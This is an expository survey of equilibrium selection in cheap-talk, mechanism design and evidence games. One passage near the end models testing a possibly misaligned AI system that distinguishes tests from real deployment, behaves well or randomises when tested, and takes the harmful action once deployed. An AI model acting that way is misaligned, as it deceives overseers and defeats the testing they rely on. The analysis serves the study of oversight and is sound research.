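Joseph Farrell's answer was to put the shared language into the theory. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumes that the receiver understands the literal meaning of an unexpected statement and only has to decide whether to believe it. Take an equilibrium and a statement of the form "my type is in K", where K is some set of types. The statement is credible if:

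1. every type in K strictly gains when the receiver believes the statement and responds optimally, and
2. no type outside K gains.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no unused statement is credible. Farrell assumes that an unused statement exists for every possible K. A sender who chose at random among all the words in the language would leave none unused, but Farrell finds this implausible because people may prefer short and simple messages.

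An example in Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) shows how the test removes babbling. An employer must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the two are equally likely. The table gives Sally's payoff and then the employer's.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

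If the employer ignores what Sally says, it gives her the undemanding job, because that is worth 1.5 on average and the demanding one only 0.5. Sally then gets 0 if her ability is high, but she would get 2 if the employer believed her statement "my ability is high". If her ability is low, being believed when she says the same thing would lower her payoff from 1 to 0. The statement is therefore credible, and babbling fails the test. Honest reporting passes because it already gives each type its best payoff.

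The test doesn't always favour more information. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The employer can hire her for either task or as a manager who chooses between them. She gets 2 if hired for the right task, 1 if hired for the wrong one and 3 as a manager. The employer gets 5, −2 and 3 respectively. If each task is equally likely to be the right one and Sally says nothing useful, the employer makes her a manager.

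There is also an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task and gets 2. But "I won't tell you" would get her 3 whichever task is right, so that statement is credible and full revelation fails. Full revelation would hold only if the employer interpreted every refusal to answer as a coded way of naming one of the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin call logically consistent but ludicrous.

Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested this reasoning in the laboratory. The sender has type s or t with equal probability and can name either type or say "I won't tell you my type". The sender's payoffs in two of the games are:

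| | Sender reveals type | Receiver believes the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, type s | 20 | 30 |
| Game 1, type t | 20 | 30 |
| Game 2, type s | 20 | 50 |
| Game 2, type t | 20 | 10 |

In game 1 both types gain from refusing, so the refusal is credible and full revelation is not neologism-proof. In game 2 only type s gains, so a refusal would reveal that the sender is type s. Full revelation was more common in game 2, where it is neologism-proof. Joint benefit cannot explain the difference, because in both games the sender prefers babbling on average (30 to 20) and the receiver prefers full revelation.

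Lai and Lim also ran sessions with meaningless symbols and gave senders a third symbol after 20 rounds. Among groups that had learned to communicate with two symbols, the third disrupted communication less often in game 2. Without a common language, behaviour varied much more from group to group, as one would expect if the literal meaning of words explains part of the test's success.

### When no equilibrium survives

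Farrell's test can also reject everything. It did so in the earlier game where babbling was the only equilibrium and one type would gain by announcing itself. It does so too in the example with a uniform state, quadratic losses and a bias of b = 0.05, where the equilibria have one, two or three intervals:

| Intervals | Highest action in equilibrium | A credible new statement | Action if the receiver believes it |
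|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "The state is above 0.6" | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | "The state is above 0.733" | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.733 | "The state is above 0.756" | 0.878 |

In the last row, a sender who sees 0.756 wants an action of 0.806, which is halfway between 0.733 and 0.878. Senders with higher states prefer 0.878, and senders with lower states prefer their equilibrium action, so the statement is true of exactly the senders who want to make it. Sobel notes that the Crawford–Sobel model with an upward bias generally allows statements of this kind. In the uniform case, the test rejects babbling even when b is between 1/4 and 1/2, where babbling is the only equilibrium.

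Stiglitz's objection applies here as well. If senders with states above 0.756 switch to the new statement, the old top message means that the state is between 0.467 and 0.756, so the receiver should respond to it with 0.611 instead of 0.733. A sender who sees 0.7 wants 0.75. She was content with 0.733, but she prefers 0.878, the response to the new statement, to 0.611. She will therefore make the new statement too, although it is false. Zeng's persuasiveness avoids this problem by requiring another equilibrium that gives the statement its meaning.

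The test also assumes that the conversation ends after the new statement. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* adapts Farrell's test to a setting where the principal cannot cut off communication. In the uniform example, a receiver who believed "above 0.756" and was about to choose 0.878 could then hear "above 0.852", which would be credible by the same calculation. If the receiver expected senders above 0.852 to make the second statement, the first would no longer lead to 0.878.

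Neologism-proofness often rejects every equilibrium, but it can still be useful in games where it selects one. Lai and Lim report that in an experiment by Adrian de Groot Ruiz and colleagues, it predicted well when it left a single equilibrium. When it did not, a graded version predicted best. This version ranks equilibria by how often credible deviations arise and how large they are, so a small deviation no longer rules out an equilibrium.

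### No incentive to separate

Applied papers usually study the most informative Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel reach the same selection without appealing to joint benefit, through a condition on one type only. An equilibrium satisfies no incentive to separate (NITS) if the lowest type does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its type:

Uˢ(a(0), 0) ≥ Uˢ(aᴿ(0), 0),

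where Uˢ is the sender's payoff, a(0) is the equilibrium action in state 0 and aᴿ(0) is the receiver's best action in that state.

In the uniform example, a sender in state 0 wants an action of b. Revealing the state would lead to action 0, which is b below what the sender wants. In an equilibrium whose first interval has length t₁, the action is t₁/2, so the condition is |t₁/2 − b| ≤ b, or t₁ ≤ 4b. With b = 0.05, the first interval can be at most 0.2 long.

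| Intervals | Length of first interval | Action in state 0 | Distance from the sender's ideal, 0.05 | Passes NITS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | no |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.017 | yes |

Only the most informative equilibrium passes NITS, whatever the value of b. In an equilibrium with N intervals, the first has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which is at most 4b, as NITS requires, exactly when 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1. An equilibrium with N + 1 intervals exists exactly when 2bN(N + 1) < 1, so an equilibrium fails NITS if and only if there is another with one more interval.

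Part of this holds beyond the uniform case. Chen, Kartik and Sobel prove that whenever an equilibrium with N intervals fails NITS, another exists with N + 1, so at least one equilibrium always passes. Under a regularity condition that most applied models satisfy, only the most informative equilibrium passes. Without that condition, several can pass. Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and the bias is 0.1. Babbling fails, but full revelation passes, and so does an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0.

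NITS imposes part of Farrell's test. If an equilibrium fails NITS, some statement of the form "the state is below t" is credible against it. For the two-interval equilibrium, "below 0.067" is such a statement. A credible statement such as "above 0.756" does not by itself rule out an equilibrium under NITS, which is why at least one equilibrium always survives.

One reason to treat low and high statements differently is that the sender's basic temptation is to exaggerate. Every sender would rather reveal the true state than have the receiver think that the state is 0, so a claim to be the lowest type deserves less suspicion than a claim to be a high one. Chen, Kartik and Sobel also consider senders who can prove that the state is no higher than it really is. A committee that meets behind closed doors can do something like this, since the time of its announcement puts an upper limit on how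 long it deliberated. Such proof would upset exactly the equilibria that fail NITS. Proof that the state is no lower than it really is would change the game far more, because the highest type would use it, then the next highest, until all types had revealed themselves.

Their other arguments use models that depart slightly from cheap talk. In the first, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. In the second, lying has a small cost. As these chances or costs shrink to zero, the equilibria approach only cheap-talk equilibria that satisfy NITS, provided that senders with higher states never send lower messages. The second model also requires that the receiver's action never fall as the message rises. Without the restriction on senders, every cheap-talk equilibrium is a limit in a finite version of the first model.

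NITS can also select an equilibrium when the sender has a veto. In a model by Steven Matthews, a proposer whose ideal outcome is 0 makes an offer to a chooser, who accepts it or keeps the status quo of 1. Only the chooser knows their ideal point, t, and they can send a message before the offer. Suppose t is uniform between 0 and 1 and losses are quadratic. If the message is uninformative, the proposer's best offer is 1/3, which choosers with t up to 2/3 accept. A chooser with t = 0 would rather reveal this and get 0, so the uninformative equilibrium fails NITS. In the other equilibrium, choosers with t below 0.207 say that they are accommodating and get an offer of 0. The rest get an offer of 0.414 and accept it if t is at most 0.707. This equilibrium passes NITS, and the proposer's expected loss is 0.379, compared with 0.407 in the uninformative equilibrium.

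### Ordered messages and adjustment

Gordon and colleagues select the most informative equilibrium by restricting strategies. They assume that messages have a natural order, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and that both players respect it. Senders with higher states never send lower messages, and the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action. In the matching game at the start of this section, this stops the players from using the words backwards. Honest reporting then weakly dominates the sender's other strategies, because it never hurts the sender and helps if the receiver responds to the message. In the Crawford–Sobel model with the same regularity condition, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves only the most informative outcome.

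The same outcome emerges if the players keep adjusting to each other. Suppose everyone in the uniform example says "high" and the receiver chooses 0.5. Since messages are ordered, the receiver must attribute an unexpected "low" to the lowest state and respond with 0. Senders with states below 0.2 prefer this to 0.5, so they start to say "low". The receiver then responds to the two messages with 0.1 and 0.6, so senders with states up to 0.3 say "low". As this continues, the boundary approaches 0.4 if there are two messages, and play approaches the three-interval equilibrium if there are three or more.

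Adjustment also reverses the effect of the statement that made the three-interval equilibrium fail Farrell's test. If senders with states above 0.756 begin to say so and both sides keep adjusting, all the boundaries move down, and the lowest interval disappears in the eleventh round. The remaining boundaries then return to 0.133 and 0.467.

Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, selects equilibria that are iteratively stable, meaning that repeated best responses lead back to them from any nearby strategies. With an upward bias, this normally leaves one equilibrium, which has the maximum number of actions, even in games where several pass NITS. The criterion also applies when the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does in low states and a lower one in high states. NITS is hard to apply there because either extreme type could count as the lowest. If such a game is symmetric,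 the stable equilibrium has one action fewer than the maximum.

### Burned money

Senders can often burn money in public as well as talk, an option that David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added to the Crawford–Sobel model in 2000. Unlike education in the job market, burning money costs every type the same, but it can still reveal the state. In the uniform example with b = 0.05, suppose a sender who sees state t burns 0.1t. If the receiver infers the state from the amount, a sender who pretends that the state is s loses (s − t − 0.05)² + 0.1s. This is smallest at s = t, so the sender reveals the state and the receiver's loss falls to zero. The sender burns 0.05 on average and has an expected loss of 0.0525, compared with about 0.018 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

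Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. They claimed that any cheap-talk equilibrium can be extended by adding a range of fully revealed states at the top, without losing any of its messages. Their proof overlooked that moving a boundary between intervals changes the receiver's actions on both sides of it. Kartik proves a weaker version in which the revealed states replace the top interval. For example, starting from the two-interval equilibrium, senders with states below 0.4 pool and burn no money, while those above reveal the state and burn 0.06 + 0.1(t − 0.4).

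D1 can apply when senders can burn money, because the receiver may see an amount that nobody burns in equilibrium, but it still rules out little. Suppose the players babble, nobody burns anything and the receiver chooses 0.5. If a sender could unexpectedly burn 0.01, a sender in state 0 would do so for an action below about 0.489, and a sender in state 1 would do so for an action above about 0.509. Neither type gains from every response that the other would accept, so D1 excludes neither. The receiver can therefore believe that the two are equally likely and still choose 0.5, so no sender gains by burning money. Kartik shows that every cheap-talk equilibrium survives D1 in this way if the limit on burning is small and a sender in state 0 wants a lower action than the babbling one.

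D1 does remove the babbling equilibrium in which no sender burns money when the bias is at least 1/2. Every sender would burn money only for a higher action, and the sender in state 1 is the most willing to do so. Under D1, the receiver attributes any burned money to that sender, so that sender can gain by burning a tiny amount. But babbling is the only cheap-talk equilibrium when the bias is this large, so this result does not help select among cheap-talk equilibria.

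To get a sharper prediction, Kartik uses monotonic D1, introduced by Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov. It adds the requirements that senders with higher states burn at least as much money and that the receiver never lowers their estimate of the state after seeing more money burned. Under the usual regularity condition, only the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium remains as the limit on burning shrinks to zero.

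If the limit is 0.001, for example, all senders in the three-interval equilibrium burn the full amount, and the receiver infers that anyone who burns less is in state 0. A sender in state 0 loses about 0.0013 by conforming and 0.0025 by burning nothing, so it conforms. In the two-interval equilibrium, this sender would lose 0.0235 by conforming, so the equilibrium breaks down. The lowest type can reveal itself without burning money, which is why the limit satisfies NITS. Kartik warns that monotonic D1 is a strong assumption in this model, since higher types have no cost advantage in burning money.

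### Small uncertainty about the sender's preferences

Informative talk is much more fragile when the sender wants the same thing in every state, because the sender must then be indifferent between messages in every state, not only at a boundary. Farrell's test helps little in such games. All types have the same preferences, so only a statement that covers them all could be credible, and that statement yields no more than the babbling payoff.

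*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2024) uses an example by Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid. The sender is like a seller with two products, and the receiver is like a customer. The two states are equally likely.

| Customer's action | Seller's payoff | Customer's payoff in state 1 | Customer's payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
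| Buy nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Buy product 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Buy product 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Without information, the customer buys nothing. In one informative equilibrium, the seller always recommends product 2 in state 2. In state 1, the seller recommends product 1 two-thirds of the time and product 2 otherwise. A recommendation of product 1 proves that the state is 1, so the customer buys product 1. A recommendation of product 2 makes state 2 three times as likely as state 1. This leaves the customer indifferent between buying product 2 and buying nothing, and the customer buys it half the time. Either recommendation earns the seller 1 on average, so the seller has no reason to deviate.

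In a range of other equilibria, the seller makes both recommendations in both states but recommends the suitable product three-quarters of the time. The customer is indifferent after either recommendation and buys product 1 twice as often as product 2, so both recommendations earn the seller the same amount. Depending on the equilibrium, that amount can be anything between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that selling product 2 is worth 2.01 to the seller in state 2 and still 2 in state 1. For the seller to be indifferent in both states, the customer would have to buy product 1 exactly 2 times as often as product 2 and also 2.01 times as often. This is possible only if the customer never buys either, so these equilibria disappear. The first informative equilibrium survives, because only the seller in state 1 has to be indifferent. In state 2, recommending product 2 is now worth 1.005 to the seller,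 while recommending product 1 is worth 1.

If the sale were worth 1.99 in state 2, that equilibrium would also fail. An equilibrium that had to survive every small change in preferences would give the sender only a payoff that is possible without communication. Steg and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement. They call an equilibrium robust if, arbitrarily close to the original preferences, there is a whole range of preferences that support an equilibrium close to it. They prove that in games with two states, some robust equilibrium always gives the sender the highest equilibrium payoff.

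Informative equilibria are even harder to sustain if the customer doesn't know the seller's exact preferences. Suppose the value of selling product 2 varies continuously around 2 from one seller to another but does not depend on the state. Whatever the customer does, almost every seller strictly prefers one recommendation and makes it in both states. The customer then learns something about the seller's tastes but nothing about which product is suitable. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, shows that no informative equilibrium survives all private variations of this kind. Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics had already reached this conclusion for an earlier model with multidimensional states.

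Communication can survive if a slight dependence on the state outweighs these private tastes. Barton describes which equilibria can survive by linking each state to every message the sender uses in it. Equilibria whose links form a closed loop do not survive. In the seller's game, the equilibria in which the seller makes both recommendations in both states contain such a loop, but the one in which recommending product 1 proves state 1 does not. A seller who cares slightly about the customer would support that equilibrium, because product 2 is worth more to the customer in state 2.

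With two states, such empathy, or a slight dislike of lying, supports every loop-free equilibrium, but with more states either can make communication harder. Barton gives the example of a salesperson with products of different quality, who can persuade the customer only if the customer risks a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares somewhat about the customer won't cause that mistake, so only babbling survives, although persuasion would have left both better off.

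## Why do theorists select the equilibrium that is best for the principal?

Many applied papers skip refinements such as D1 and analyse the principal-optimal equilibrium, the one that gives the principal the highest expected payoff. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) report in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* that most of the literature on games with partial or coarse evidence selects the receiver's preferred equilibrium when there are several. In the approval game, where the principal gets 1, 0.2 or 0 depending on the equilibrium, a paper that selects this way would study only the equilibrium with payoff 1.

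Theorists select the principal's best equilibrium in two situations. Sometimes the game is fixed, as when the principal has a veto and cannot give it up, and selecting her favourite equilibrium is then an assumption about how people will behave. In other cases the principal also chooses the rules, and the theorist looks for the combination of rules and equilibrium that is best for her. If the principal could choose the rules of the approval game, she would give up the veto and get a payoff of 1 without anyone having to select an equilibrium.

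### The revelation principle

A principal who can choose any rules has a vast number of mechanisms to consider, with any set of messages and any number of rounds. The revelation principle reduces this to a manageable problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Myerson later developed the most general one. The principle is that a direct mechanism, in which agents simply report their types and have no reason to lie, can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. With one agent, the proof takes three steps:

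1. Take any mechanism and any one of its equilibria. Let m(t) be the message that type t sends in it.
2. Build a direct mechanism in which an agent who reports type s gets whatever the message m(s) would have brought in the original.
3. In the original equilibrium, type t liked m(t) at least as much as m(s). Type t therefore likes an honest report at least as much as reporting s.

Theorists can find the best outcome that any mechanism can achieve in any equilibrium by searching only the direct mechanisms in which honest reporting is optimal for the agent. But the constraints require only that the agent do at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, so the solution is a mechanism together with one of its equilibria. Under the head office's menu of two budgets, for example, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but a manager who needs nothing is just as happy to report a need of 1. Doing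 so would raise the office's expected loss from 0.01 to 0.61.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledges that the revelation principle does not address multiple equilibria. In work from 1977, Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when a mechanism can be designed so that all its equilibria are optimal. That work founded implementation theory.

The principle also relies on commitment. An agent who reports honestly reveals his type to the principal, and he may prefer to lie if he expects her to exploit that knowledge. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a principal who can commit to today's mechanism but not to tomorrow's. For example, a buyer who admits today to valuing a product highly may face a high price tomorrow if he doesn't get the product today.

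In Doval and Skreta's solution, the agent reports her type privately to the mechanism, which shows the principal only a belief about that type, such as "high with probability 0.7". The mechanism controls how much the principal learns, and the design problem includes a new constraint that the principal's later choices must be optimal given what she has learned. Doval and Skreta prove that these mechanisms reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the game in which the principal can offer more general mechanisms. Because their result covers all equilibrium outcomes, a theorist who wants a single prediction must still select one.

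### Announcing how to play

One justification for selecting the principal's preferred equilibrium is that the principal writes the rules and can also tell the players how to play. If the principal describes an equilibrium, and each player expects the others to follow it, no player gains by deviating.

*Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2011) discusses a game in which two players each choose between two actions. If both choose the first, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they fail to coordinate, both get 0. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium, but publicly announcing one would give each player a reason to expect it. Thomas Schelling called an equilibrium that stands out in this way focal. An equilibrium can also be focal without an announcement. In another of Maskin's examples, one equilibrium is focal because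 it gives both players 9, while the other gives them 1.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a version of the argument in which a principal who can commit fully should also be able to steer others towards her favourite equilibrium. They find it less convincing when her commitment is weak. This is a serious limitation, because principals without commitment are the most likely to face several equilibria. It is also hard to see who would announce the equilibrium in Spence's job market, where no single employer sets the rules.

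Maskin does not rely on announcements, and notes that players may have good reason not to believe one another's. He argues that Nash equilibrium is a better prediction in mechanism design than elsewhere because a designer can make sure that players know the rules, and can often choose rules with a unique equilibrium. Sometimes she can even choose rules that give each player a best strategy whatever the others do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them does best to bid that amount. These are reasons to choose a mechanism that needs no equilibrium selection, but not reasons to expect players to find the best equilibrium of a mechanism that has several.

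With more than one principal, it may be impossible to break ties in favour of all of them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two combinations of offers from two principals, and each principal prefers a different combination. Whichever the agent chooses, one principal gets the combination she likes less and may want to change her offer. Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, notes that breaking ties in the principal's favour is standard when there is only one. Feng gives an example with several principals in which each principal's offer would be optimal if ties went her way, but the offers are not part of an equilibrium however the agent behaves.

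### The best equilibrium as an upper bound

A theorist may study the best equilibrium without expecting anyone to play it, because if even that equilibrium is bad for the principal, so are all the others. In Dessein's uniform example, delegation is better for the principal than the most informative communication equilibrium, and therefore better than every other communication equilibrium.

The sender's payoff under commitment provides a more general bound. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that a sender who can commit to how she releases information does at least as well as in any cheap-talk equilibrium, whatever the prior and the players' preferences. She could commit to the strategy she uses in that equilibrium, and the receiver would have no reason to respond differently.

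In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) look for such a bound in a model of AI testing. A principal must decide whether to deploy an AI system that is misaligned with probability π and otherwise shares her goals. She can run tests first. A deployed system takes either a good action, which gives her G, or a bad one, which gives her −1. A misaligned system gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one. If she doesn't deploy the system, everyone gets 0.

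Let G = 2 and π = 0.4. If the principal could screen perfectly, she would deploy only aligned systems and get 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If she relied on the prior alone, she would deploy every system and get 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

Suppose the system can tell a test from the real task. Both types want to be deployed, and in a test either type can take whichever action makes deployment more likely without lowering its payoff. Both types therefore have the same chance of deployment in every equilibrium. The principal's expected payoff is that chance times 0.8, so testing cannot give her more than 0.8.

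Chen and colleagues state the same bound for a harder case, in which the system remembers earlier episodes but cannot tell whether the current one is a test, and the principal cannot commit to a testing plan. They reason backwards from the last possible episode, which must be real, so a misaligned system takes the bad action there. They argue that passing the tests leaves the principal's belief at the prior. But if a misaligned system randomises in tests, passing is evidence of alignment, and the bound fails.

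For example, let R = 1/2 and suppose the principal can run at most one test. She deploys the system immediately with probability 1/4. Otherwise she tests it and deploys it only if it takes the good action. An aligned system always takes the good action. A misaligned system takes the good action with probability 1/4 in the first episode, and takes the bad action in the second episode, if there is one.

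- **The misaligned system** expects 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 from the bad action in the first episode. The good action brings −1 if the episode is real and 1/2 later if it is a test, which is also 1/8 on average.
- **The principal** expects 1.2 + 0.4 × (1/4 × 2 − 3/4) = 1.1 from immediate deployment. Testing first gives her 1.2 − 0.4 × 1/4, which is also 1.1.

Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a PBE, and it gives the principal more than 0.8. An upper bound is useful only if it covers every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise.

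Chen and colleagues also study systems that forget earlier episodes, perhaps because the principal resets them. They find that a principal without commitment can then get as much as 1.2, or arbitrarily close to it, if she can run enough tests. This result uses multiselves agent equilibrium, because a game with such forgetting may have no Nash equilibrium of the usual kind. It is therefore not directly comparable with a bound on PBE.

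An upper bound supports only negative conclusions. A high payoff in the best equilibrium shows only that a good outcome is possible.

### When both players want the same equilibrium

Sometimes the agent would also choose the principal's favourite. In Crawford and Sobel's model with quadratic losses, the sender's loss, (a − t − b)², expands to

(a − t)² − 2b(a − t) + b².

The first term is the receiver's loss. After each message, the receiver's action equals the average state given that message, so a − t averages zero and so does the middle term. The two players' expected losses therefore differ by b² in every equilibrium, as in the uniform example, whatever the distribution of states. An equilibrium that is better for one player is better for the other by the same amount.

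There is good reason to expect the most informative equilibrium if the players agree on how to communicate before the sender learns the state. For example, an agency and its field officers might agree on the categories in a report form before any cases arrive. Both would want the finest categories that the officers could be trusted to use honestly.

The sender and receiver can disagree about which equilibrium is better once the sender knows the state. With b = 0.05, a sender who sees a state of 0.6 wants an action of 0.65. She gets 0.7 in the equilibrium with two intervals and 0.733 in the one with three, so she prefers the less informative equilibrium. The same is true for all states between 0.083 and 0.2 and between 0.45 and 0.667, which make up a third of the total. Asking an informed sender which equilibrium she prefers would not resolve the disagreement, because her answer would reveal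 something about the state.

The argument also depends on the sender's bias being the same in every state. In Lai and Lim's experimental games, the sender does better on average under babbling, while the receiver does better under full revelation, so neither equilibrium can be selected on the grounds that both players prefer it.

### When the best equilibrium matches commitment

In some games, the principal's best equilibrium gives her as much as she could get by committing to a rule. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give the example of a television producer who wants a guest with strong views. A candidate is one of four types:

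| Candidate | Probability | Can speak as | Does the producer want them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.2 | a hawk | yes |
| Dove | 0.2 | a dove | yes |
| Pretender | 0.3 | a hawk or a dove | no |
| Ignorant | 0.3 | neither | no |

Any candidate can also stay silent, and all of them want to be invited. If the producer rejects everyone, she makes a mistake with probability 0.4. Her best rule is to invite anyone who states a view. She then makes a mistake only when the candidate is a pretender, which happens with probability 0.3.

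The producer might want to break this rule, since pretenders outnumber hawks. But if pretenders speak as hawks half the time and as doves half the time, a candidate who sounds like a hawk is genuine with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or 4/7, so the producer is willing to invite them. More generally, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are finitely many states and the listener can only accept or reject, any rule that is optimal with commitment is also the listener's strategy in some sequential equilibrium.

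The result can fail when the listener has three options. In another of their examples, the state is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The speaker can always send message 1, but can send message 2 only in state 2. The listener gets 1 if action 1 or 2 matches the state, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 for action 3. The speaker always prefers action 1 to action 2, and action 2 to action 3.

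With commitment, the listener answers message 2 with action 2 and message 1 with action 3. The speaker then sends message 2 whenever possible, and the listener gets 0.6. But since the speaker then sends message 1 only in state 1, a listener without commitment would answer it with action 1 instead, and the speaker would send message 1 in both states. In every equilibrium without commitment, the listener gets 0.2.

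Even when one equilibrium matches commitment, there may be others. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, raise this objection to Glazer and Rubinstein's result and see no good reason to select the matching one. The producer's problem, like the approval game, has a deadlock in which every candidate stays silent and the producer rejects everyone, including anyone who unexpectedly states a view. Rejecting a candidate who sounds like a hawk is right if she thinks he is at least as likely to be a pretender as a hawk, and the prior odds already favour a pretender by three to two. D1 doesn't rule out this belief, because a hawk and a pretender gain equally from an invitation.

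Hart and colleagues find a class of games where the match between the equilibrium outcome and the commitment outcome is much less arbitrary. In their example, a dean sets a professor's salary and wants it to be as close as possible to the professor's value. The professor wants the highest possible salary, and can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value | Salary in equilibrium |
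|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 25% | 90 | 90 |
| None | 50% | 60 | 50 |
| Negative | 25% | 30 | 50 |

A professor with positive evidence shows it, and one with negative evidence hides it. When the dean sees no evidence, the professor's average value is (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50, so that is the salary. If the dean's loss is the square of the error, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10² + 0.25 × 20² = 150.

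Suppose the dean could commit to a salary for each kind of evidence. To persuade professors with negative evidence to reveal it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as professors with no evidence. But those with negative evidence are worth less, so paying them more would move at least one of the two salaries further from the professor's value than a common salary would. The dean would therefore pay both groups 50, the best common salary, and would do no better than without commitment.

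This game has a unique sequential equilibrium. To add another, Hart and colleagues split the professors with positive evidence into two groups. Those with only positive evidence make up 20% of all professors and are worth 102 each. Those who also have negative evidence, which they can hide, make up 5% and are worth 42 each. The average value across the two groups is still 90, and the equilibrium above still exists. But there is now a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60.

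Babbling is an equilibrium only if the dean pays at most 60 for unexpected positive evidence. The dean must therefore believe there is at most a 0.3 probability that the professor has only positive evidence, although such professors are four times as common as those who are hiding something. D1 allows this belief because both groups gain from any salary above 60.

Hart and colleagues rule out babbling by assuming that truth has a slight advantage. The agent tells the whole truth whenever doing so earns at least as much as anything else, and there is always a tiny chance that the whole truth comes out. If a professor unexpectedly shows positive evidence, the dean then takes it to be all the evidence the professor has and would pay 102, so babbling is no longer an equilibrium. Hart and colleagues call the remaining equilibria "truth-leaning". They prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium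 gives both players the same payoffs as the best mechanism with commitment, under two conditions. Every type of agent must want the highest possible reward, and, for any belief about the agent, the principal's payoff must rise up to one ideal reward and fall beyond it.

With squared losses, selecting the dean's favourite equilibrium doesn't change the professors' average salary, which is 60 in every equilibrium because the dean always pays expected value. Compared with babbling, the informative equilibrium lowers the dean's expected loss from 594 to 294 and only redistributes pay among the professors.

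*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020) shows that the equivalence has limits, because a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has only finitely many actions. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds a related result under other conditions when the sender is the principal: a sender who can choose which of several verifiable signals to reveal can often get the full commitment payoff without being able to commit.

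Gieczewski and Titova support the selection in evidence games by appealing to the sender's incentives. Their test rejects an equilibrium if some group of types could announce a joint deviation that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain once the receiver understood who had joined. The test rejects the dean's babbling equilibrium because the two groups with positive evidence could announce that they will show it. Nobody else can show such evidence, and the two groups' salary would rise from 60 to 90. The test also rejects the producer's deadlock because hawks, doves and pretenders could announce that they will state a view, with pretenders dividing evenly between the two sides, and all three types would be invited.

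The same test can reject the equilibrium that is best for the principal. In another of Gieczewski and Titova's examples, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country, and the two are equally likely. The incumbent can reveal this or stay silent, and cares only about re-election. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger who suits the country, 0 from electing the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent.

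If the incumbent always stays silent, the voter learns nothing and re-elects the incumbent. The voter would prefer an equilibrium in which the incumbent reveals the truth and loses office. To sustain it, the voter must believe that silence is at least 90% likely to come from one particular state, even though the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both. In either state, the incumbent could announce that it will say nothing, and would gain if the voter believed it. The revealing equilibrium gives the voter a payoff of 1, the same as if the voter could commit to voting out a silent incumbent, but it depends on a belief that is hard to defend.

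### When the choice hardly matters

Theorists also select the principal's favourite equilibrium in persuasion games, where the principal is a sender who commits to an experiment before learning the state. They usually do this by assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. Lipnowski and colleagues ask when this assumption affects the sender's payoff.

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's standard example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Lipnowski and colleagues use a version in which a quarter of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and a third of the innocent ones. This investigation implicates half of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them.

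If the judge would acquit when indifferent, the prosecutor can make the evidence slightly stronger, for instance by implicating fewer innocent defendants, so that 51% of those implicated are guilty. The judge then strictly prefers to convict, and the conviction rate falls only from 50% to about 49%. Since the prosecutor can get as close to 50% as she likes, no equilibrium can give her a lower rate than that.

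Lipnowski and colleagues change the example so that a convicting judge can impose either life in prison or the death penalty and is indifferent between them. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. If the judge always chooses life when convicting, the prosecutor's payoff is 0.5. If the judge would choose death, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing and gets 0. Every payoff between 0 and 0.5 occurs in some equilibrium, because no evidence about guilt can break the judge's tie between the two sentences.

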